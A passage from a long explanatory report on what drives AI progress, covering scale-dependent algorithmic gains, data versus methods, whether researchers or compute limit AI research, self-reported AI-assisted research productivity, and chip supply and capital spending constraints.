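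Small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the total gain over that distance. With the measured results at 10^16 calculations held fixed, the total gain falls to 485 if the gap between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller than measured, and rises to 35,860 if it is 25 percent larger. An earlier version of the study implied a gain of more than 20,000 at 10^23 calculations. The two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the progress throughout the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but the total is only a rough estimate.

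The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and very few studied how to do the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did between two procedures for training Transformers. Researchers long believed that one was inherently worse, until a 2025 study found that the difference was very small with the right settings.

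Other studies give the extrapolation some support, at least up to the compute budgets of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer had about a 77-fold advantage at that scale, and Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed a 60-fold gain to it. A study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with size than LSTMs did. But several studies of other designs found that changing the architecture hardly affects the exponent.

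Cunningham and colleagues consider it proven that algorithmic progress has favoured large-scale training. Ho is more cautious about relying on a single study. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly good, but the size of that advantage at the frontier remains uncertain.

The study also stops at 2023 and covers only pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the later move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though it also made models more expensive to run. If that is right, the move was a larger advance than Chinchilla rebalancing was at 2023 scale.

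### How much compute it took to invent these methods

A method that needs enormous compute to show its full value may still take little compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

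The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 calculations in total, on one machine with eight chips, or about 1/325 of the budget that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a single notable model in 2023. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no calculations to develop. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could check the result without training a whole model, though they often needed many chips to test it.

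Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. About half needed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

But the cost of innovation is rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must have been spending more. If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10^24 calculations by 2028.

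Barnett's totals also leave out a great deal. Researchers rarely publish their failed experiments, and a method's first paper often doesn't include the larger tests that show whether it works at scale. The amount of compute used was therefore higher than the totals, perhaps much higher. But the inventors might have managed with less if they had needed to, so the totals don't show the minimum compute required.

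As with Project Hindsight and TRACES, a count of innovations doesn't show how much each one mattered. But the most valuable one, the Transformer, could still have been developed under the hardware limit, because its inventors used only about 1 percent of the computing power of eight H100 chips.

Recognising a good idea may be harder than having it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods whose benefits depend on scale can look ordinary in small experiments, and some might even make small models worse. A laboratory with little compute could invent such a method and abandon it. More compute would help researchers find important ideas by letting them test more candidates at the scale where the differences appear.

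### New data or new methods?

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* argues that AI's major advances came from new sources of data rather than from new methods. It matches four breakthroughs with four sources:

| Breakthrough | Source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks for images (2012) | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs |
| Transformer language models (from 2017) | Text from across the web |
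| Training on human feedback (2022) | People's judgements of which answers are good |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers |

According to the article, the basic methods behind all four existed by the 1990s. If nobody had invented the Transformer, researchers might have trained LSTMs or some other design on the web instead. As evidence, the article describes a group that spent about a year adjusting a different type of model until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data.

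That result suggests that the Transformer is replaceable, but not that just any older design would have been good enough. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an LSTM would have needed more than 1,000 times as much compute to match a Transformer at the scale of 2023. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, few companies would have paid a hundred times as much to train an equally capable model. The web was valuable as training data partly because researchers had found a design that could learn from so much of it at a reasonable cost.

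Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a more direct test. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author took a typical published training recipe and a typical public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 calculations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

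This supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for progress that compute doesn't explain. But Patel's experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to Transformers, the change of method that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Data may have mattered more than methods after 2019, even though the Transformer mattered most over the whole period.

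The separate gains also overstate the combined gain, as they did in the ablation experiments. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44-fold, but when Patel's team measured the two improvements together, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The team describes the two effects on test scores as mostly independent, but effects that add up in scores do not have to multiply when converted into compute.

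The advantage of better data may shrink in larger models. Removing poor text helps a small model because it can retain only a limited amount. A large model can learn from nearly everything, and strict filtering may leave so little text that developers have to train it on the same pages dozens of times. By contrast, many improvements to training recipes kept large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments hardly measure.

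The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on the simpler collection from 2019. The tests mostly used ordinary English, so the Pile's variety did little to raise scores.

Patel's results support the view that data matters, but not the claim that progress depends on finding new sources of it. Most of the collections came from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. The 2019 collection kept pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers were training separate models to predict which pages would improve a language model. A better filter is an idea in the economic sense, because any number of developers can use it. Finding one is also a good example of industrial-scale progress, because developers can try many filters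 and measure which works best.

Filtering can't continue indefinitely, because the archive contains only so much good text. Companies now also pay for new data to be created. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and that the data supplier Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue. Ho thinks better data probably explains why capabilities kept improving in the year before his post, when training compute grew little. If he is right, some of the progress usually attributed to better algorithms came from data that companies can buy.

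## Is AI research limited by researchers or by computing power?

Companies need to test data filters, network designs and training procedures before they can rely on them, and each test takes researchers' time and computing power. If researchers' time is scarcer, AI systems that can do research could speed up progress without more chips, but if computing power for experiments is scarcer, progress will keep depending on the supply of chips even after AI systems take over most of the researchers' work.

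### From an idea to a finished model

A new idea usually goes through four stages before it becomes part of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time:

1. In a small trial, a researcher writes the code and trains small models with and without the change. This mostly takes the researcher's time.
2. In a larger trial, the company trains bigger models to see whether the advantage lasts. Most of the code already exists, so this mainly takes compute.
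3. During integration, engineers combine the change with others that have passed their trials. This takes a lot of both inputs, because gains that researchers measured separately may not multiply when combined.
4. In the full run, the company trains the final model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said that small experiments are limited mostly by the time it takes to write the code, and large ones by computing power. Companies usually find bugs at small scale, so better programming would save little time in large runs. But small experiments can't replace all the large ones. One researcher, for example, thought that training on human feedback might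 not improve GPT-2, though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

An invented example shows how the costs shift between stages. Suppose that a full run takes 10,000 units of compute, and that about one idea in ten passes each stage:

| Stage | Number of runs | Compute per run | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Larger trials | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Integration | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
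| Full run | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Small trials make up 90 percent of the runs but use only 3 percent of the compute. If AI systems wrote the code, the company could try ten times as many ideas. But if one in ten still passed, the larger trials would need 100,000 units of compute, more than three times the company's original compute budget. Automating the programming would therefore make compute the bottleneck, unless the AI systems were also better at choosing which ideas to test.

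### Where the research compute goes

In practice, final training runs take an even smaller share than in this example. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and 9.6 percent of that went to the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

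The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years and counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Final runs' share of the total doesn't depend much on that assumption. It would be 8 percent if OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, and 12 percent if it hadn't spread the cost at all. The total may also be wrong, because the documents included projections for the last few months of the year.

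MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation itself, because chips stand idle more often during experiments.

Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies find them useful, but not that compute is scarcer than researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute made up the rest and these shares match the elasticities, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by about 26 percent (2 to the power 1/3) and doubling compute would raise it by about 59 percent, so both inputs would limit progress.

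The balance between researchers and computing power may not have changed much recently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the share used for research and development fell to about half. If that share was about three quarters in 2024, as the spending figures suggest, OpenAI's research compute grew by a factor of about 2.7. Staff at leading companies has grown by a similar amount, an estimated two- to threefold per year.

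### What happens when researchers become abundant

If AI systems multiplied the supply of researchers by hundreds, the effect would depend on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which cost shares don't measure. A good researcher can save compute by designing a more informative experiment or stopping a hopeless one early, but running experiments still takes compute.

Economists often describe this with the following formula:

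*R* = (½*N*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*R* is research effort, *N* is the number of researchers and *E* is experimental compute, each as a multiple of today's amount. The equal weights assume that both inputs matter equally today. If *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, then *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*. The table shows how much research effort rises when compute stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 900 times | Unlimited researchers |
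|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 300 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The elasticity makes little difference at first unless it is close to zero, but it makes a huge difference with 900 times the researchers. If it is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *N*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, and research effort can't rise above (½)^(1/*ρ*). With an elasticity of 0.83, *ρ* is −0.2 and the ceiling is 2^5, or 32.

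In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company's staff numbers, wages, training compute and chip rental price in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

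The elasticity is the strength of that response. Suppose one researcher's wage buys twice as much compute as before. If compute per employee then doubles, the elasticity is 1, and if it rises sixfold, the elasticity is about 2.6. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

A second model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading AI models. It measures compute by the number of such experiments a company can run, and it gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero means that extra researchers would be almost useless without more experiments.

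The two models differ in whether they treat experiments as having become cheaper. If wages stay the same, the price of a calculation halves, and the largest training runs become ten times bigger, a calculation becomes half as expensive relative to a researcher, but an experiment near the frontier becomes five times as expensive. Over the years in the data, companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. If experiments were getting cheaper, companies were replacing researchers with compute, but if experiments were getting more expensive, they were paying more for something that researchers couldn't replace.

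Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't change the estimated elasticity if it were wrong by the same factor every year, but the true ratio probably varied over time.

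A constant ratio also means that every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year. Without variation in that number, the data can't show how companies trade experiments off against researchers. The estimate near zero is therefore much weaker evidence than its narrow margin of error suggests. The higher estimate has problems too, because it fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as similar.

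The difference between 0.89 and 2.58 matters because, if the elasticity is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider what would happen if AI systems could replace researchers completely while compute stayed fixed. In the Jones model, if the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates as long as *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning that the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of progress. If the elasticity is below 1, progress accelerates only if *β* is negative, meaning that progress gets easier as the technology improves, but evidence from older industries suggests that it gets harder.

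### What AI researchers expect

The interviews give a more direct but subjective estimate. In March 2024, interviewers asked the five researchers to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. Experimental compute would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have extra computers to run the copies.

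The researchers then estimated how soon the company would make progress that would otherwise have taken years:

| Researcher | Ordinary time | Time with AI copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

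Forethought summarises these answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. If progress is proportional to research effort and the two inputs have equal weight, that range corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between about 0.5 and 0.93 in the formula above. All five researchers therefore expected a stronger bottleneck than Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate implies, but a much weaker one than their near-zero estimate does.

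Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of jobs waiting for compute. They disagreed most about how much AI researchers could learn from the same amount of compute. Researcher 3 thought using smaller experiments wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project ten times faster. Researcher 1 expected only a 5 percent gain from this, and researcher 5 expected 15 to 20 percent.

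They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years of progress to arrive ten times faster, but expected a much smaller average speed-up over ten years of progress. This would fit a field that uses up its easiest improvements. Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to grow, from 3 times over the first three years of progress to between 5 and 10 times over ten years.

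Forethought warns that it found the researchers through its own contacts and that they probably expect faster progress than most of their colleagues. The interviews also took place before the companies had capable coding agents, so the researchers had little experience with AI agents when they judged a hypothetical AI workforce.

### Could compute become a bottleneck only later?

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that compute would soon stop any acceleration that came from software alone. As an example, they used an estimate from American manufacturing that puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment at about 0.7. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He calculates that an elasticity of that size would limit AI progress to about six times its current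 speed even with unlimited, perfectly intelligent researchers, a limit he finds implausibly low.

Davidson expects a weaker bottleneck in AI for several reasons. The manufacturing studies usually compare workplaces where the ratio of labour to equipment differs by only about a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold change. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. They also mostly measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, companies reorganise their work to suit the inputs they have, and Davidson thinks fast AI systems could do this in days or weeks.

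He also thinks that AI research can take several routes, and that it is enough for one of them to avoid the bottleneck. AI researchers might learn to extrapolate from tiny experiments, build better tools around existing models, or generate better training data. In the interviews, one researcher said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, takes little compute and is limited mainly by a shortage of skilled people.

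Davidson's best guess is that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The ceiling is then at least 32 times today's speed. He concludes that compute is unlikely to block an acceleration early on but could well do so later, and that the exact value matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table above, however, it already makes a threefold difference when labour has grown 900-fold, since research effort rises tenfold if the elasticity is 0.83 and thirtyfold if it is 1.

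One reader objected that this kind of formula understates how much researchers can speed up progress. The reader imagined a company with all of today's compute but only one researcher, who is no better than the typical employee and thinks ten times more slowly. If forecasters there used an elasticity of 0.71 and took their own situation as the starting point, they would conclude that even unlimited genius could make progress at most 5.7 times faster. But real companies with ordinary staff surely progress far more than 5.7 times faster than that one researcher would.

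The problem is that equal weights are only right if researchers and compute are in balance at the starting point, which is clearly false for a company with one researcher. If they are instead in balance today, the same formula implies that a company with a thousandth of today's labour would progress about 200 times more slowly than today's companies, and that unlimited researchers could make that smaller company progress about 1,200 times faster. The ceiling therefore depends on both the elasticity and how well balanced the two inputs are now.

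Davidson answered that today's companies seem fairly balanced between researchers and compute, since they pay good researchers very high salaries and those researchers ask for more compute. But he accepted the same reader's related point that compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by only three or four. If the elasticity were as low as in manufacturing, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and companies would have little use for more chips. This made Davidson more confident that *ρ* is above −0.2.

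He pointed out that the objection is weaker if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because the number of such experiments has changed much less than the amount of compute. Much of the dispute is about whether researchers need experiments that large. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. AI progress would then increase the supply of both researchers and experiments, so there might be no fixed input to cause a bottleneck. But Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms also raise the effective compute of the frontier model. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, their number stays the same.

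Davidson argues that past progress is evidence against the need for near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. The largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago. Yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is reasonable evidence that the total number of such experiments worldwide did not strictly limit progress. The implication for the leading companies is less clear, because they may have increased their own budgets fast enough to keep running about as many.

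He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone will at some point raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. The range is wide because researchers have measured so little. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill make the same criticism of the data and assumptions on both sides of the debate.

AI companies could collect better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose that doubling both would double the rate of progress. Doubling either one alone would then add about 41 percent if the elasticity of substitution between them is 1 and they have equal weight, but almost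 nothing if the elasticity is near zero.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity of substitution. They ask how much research effort rises when AI models improve, whatever the mixture of people, AI systems and compute behind it. In their model, AI progress becomes self-sustaining if the product of three quantities is above 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

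The return to research is the ratio *λ*/*β* in the Jones model. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year and that the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute also roughly triple, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

They take the effect of efficiency on capability from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1, which is the same slope as 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, is the one that nobody has measured. If it is *x* for each point on the index, the condition is:

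1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* > 0.15

AI progress would therefore sustain itself if each extra index point made research about 15 percent more productive. A 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, which would then add about 1 percent to research effort. With a return of 1, this is just enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress, so efficiency keeps growing at the same rate. If a point adds more than 15 percent, growth speeds up.

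Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

For a rough estimate of the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. The index rose by 16 points between them. Early studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering, and an influential one found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is:

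4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

Each point added about 9 percent, which is below the threshold. In logarithms, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56, so each improvement in AI provides a little over half the extra research effort needed to keep progress at a constant rate. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If staff still make up a third of research costs and the elasticity of substitution is 1, making them four times as productive raises research effort by only 59 percent, or about 3 percent per point.

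However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose staff were only 1.3 times as productive after the first 8 points and 4 times as productive after the next 8. The later points would then have added about 15 percent each, which is roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

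The threshold itself is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Keeping the other assumptions the same, some of the estimates from the previous section give very different results:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.43 | 36% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

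The estimate of 9 percent is already above the threshold if efficiency grows tenfold a year, but far below it if efficiency grows 1.6-fold. The conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on both the assumed threefold rate and the survey at Anthropic.

Two other assumptions probably make the threshold too low. The calculation treats better algorithms as equivalent to more compute, but innovations that depend on scale may do little for capability unless training compute also grows. It also assumes that research effort triples every year. If companies have recently been adding AI labour much faster than that, each unit of effort achieves less than the calculation implies.

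Cunningham and colleagues also outline a way to estimate the unknown quantity from spending. It equals the share of the research budget that pays for running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures how far a more capable AI can replace several less capable ones. Studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3, but they are out of date. At 0.3, AI labour would have to take about half of the research budget to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. No company has published the share it spends this way.

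### What the companies say about AI doing AI research

Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from the companies that sell it. Cunningham and colleagues collected several figures from 2026, all of them self-reported:

| Company | Claim |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimate that Claude makes them about 4 times as productive |
| Anthropic | Engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
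| Anthropic | Its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI | The share of research compute that runs AI coding tools for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months |

The figures all point to rapid growth, but none measures how much faster AI itself is improving. A company that writes eight times as much code may still have to wait for the same number of large experiments. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

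OpenAI's figure is harder to dismiss, because the company gave up other uses of scarce compute to run these tools. But a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1 percent or less. It could have risen from 0.1 to 10 percent or from 0.01 to 1 percent, and these would mean very different things for the research budget.

Anthropic's claim about research decisions is the most relevant to whether AI can relieve a shortage of compute. In the invented example at the start of this section, AI systems that only wrote code would leave the company with more ideas than it could test. If they also chose ideas better than its researchers do, more of its large experiments would succeed. But a 64 percent success rate against people is a modest advantage, and Anthropic itself chose which decisions to include and judged the results.

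The companies' own tests show that AI helps more with some research tasks than others. On optimisation problems, where a computer can score each attempt, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. But they solve few of the hardest debugging problems. AI may therefore speed up some parts of research until the remaining parts limit overall progress. Gains from optimisation can also run out. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast, however many AI systems work on it.

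METR has also tested what a company gets by buying more AI labour. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each 1 percent improvement took about $2,500 worth of their labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than the humans did, but had almost stopped making progress by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, but they suggest that these agents ran out of useful ideas long before they ran out of compute.

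## How long can investment and production keep AI growing?

The agents in METR's test ran out of useful ideas, but the leaders of most large AI companies say they can't buy as many chips as they want. If money and production determine how fast AI improves, a forecast depends on how long both can keep growing. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and that can't continue forever.

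### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four- to sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for notable AI models of all kinds has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The recent trend is less certain because companies have published little about their largest models since early 2025. Ho thinks training compute grew slowly for part of that time.

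Researchers measure the supply of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled during that year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

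The computing power of the new chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but has grown by only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock of computing power will fall towards the same rate. For example, if companies buy 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units in successive years, the total goes from 1 to 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4, growing 3.5-fold in the first step but only 2.6-fold in the last.

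To see how training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips, it helps to split it into four factors:

*T* = *K* × *s* × *f* × *d*

*K* is the world's AI computing power, *s* is one company's share of it, *f* is the fraction of that share used for the company's largest training run, and *d* is the run's duration. In 2025 *K* tripled and OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold, so *s* rose by a third. Epoch AI estimates that *d* has grown 1.4-fold each year for frontier training runs. If *f* stayed constant, the computation used in the largest run would grow by 3 × 1.33 × 1.4, or about 5.6-fold, a year. This is close to the observed fivefold growth, even though the estimates cover different years.

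Of the four factors, only *K* can keep growing indefinitely. Neither *s* nor *f* can exceed 1, and Epoch AI thinks training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit companies would reach around 2027. Once the other three factors stop rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the world's chips, or about 2.5- to 3-fold a year. At the slope given earlier for the Epoch Capabilities Index, that would cut training compute's contribution from about 10 points a year to 6 or 7.

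### Gains that happen only once

When ChatGPT came out in 2022, the world already had most of what it needed for rapid growth in AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs. A great deal of text was also already digital. Second Thoughts says AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. The estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year implies only about 200-fold by mid-2026, but either figure is far more than the chip industry could have achieved by building new factories alone.

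An industry can grow by redirecting existing capacity only until there is none left to redirect. An AI chip needs advanced logic, which does the calculations, high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic in 2025 but more than 90 percent of the other two.

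The supply of logic chips for AI could therefore grow about eightfold if chipmakers stopped making advanced chips for phones, computers and everything else. AI would use up that reserve in less than two and a half years if its demand for logic chips grew 2.5-fold a year. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because newer designs get more computing power from each wafer and factories are expanding. Taking the rest of the existing supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory would increase AI's supply of each by at most about 11 percent.

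AI companies can also get computing power from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its rival xAI. This helps Anthropic train larger models but doesn't increase the world's supply of chips.

Epoch AI gives an example in which the two leaders start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. After that, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry does.

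Companies could also make their final training runs larger by shifting compute from other research. OpenAI spent only 9.6 percent of its research compute budget on final training runs in 2024, so it could make those runs about ten times larger by giving them the whole budget, but that would leave no compute for experiments. A smaller shift could still keep training compute growing for a year or two after growth in the company's total compute slows, so someone who looked only at the largest runs would notice the slowdown late.

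### Capital

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment (capital expenditure) in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that this was 77 percent more than in 2025. By the end of October, their plans totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which tracks spending by the large cloud companies.

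It would take only a few years of such growth to reach a noticeable share of the world economy. Epoch AI describes $1 trillion as almost 1 percent of gross world product, so world output must be somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. If it is $110 trillion, 5 percent is $5.5 trillion. The number of years *n* it takes to get there satisfies:

725 × 1.77^*n* = 5,500

*n* = log(5,500/725) / log(1.77) ≈ 3.5

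If world output is $125 trillion instead, the date is about three months later. If output also grows by 5 percent a year, the date is about four months later still. A large error in the estimate of output therefore changes the date very little. Including AI spending by companies other than these four would bring the date forward.

Spending will probably slow before then. Fitzgerald expects the four firms to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, a 37 percent increase. Another year of 77 percent growth would take them to almost $1.3 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian news report, cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion, also below the trend.

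What a dollar buys matters as well. The computing power that companies get for each dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. If chips keep the same share of total spending, the growth in new computing capacity is the product of the two rates:

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in new computing capacity | Index points per year from compute, with shares and run length fixed |
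|---|---|---|
| 77% | 2.6-fold | 6.3 |
| 37% | 2.0-fold | 4.7 |
| None | 1.5-fold | 2.6 |

The last column applies only once the stock of chips is growing steadily at the new rate. If spending stopped growing, AI progress would slow but not stop, because better chips would keep adding to the supply of computing power.

The four firms can no longer pay for everything out of their profits. According to Fitzgerald, they had $62 billion left after capital spending in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta spent more than they took in during the third quarter. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

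Investors have become less willing to wait. In *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026), one portfolio manager told The Business Times that they had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex". A week later, the four firms lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after reporting their results. Spending was one cause, and slower growth in Google's search revenue was another. But Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, which suggests that at least some of the investment is paying off.

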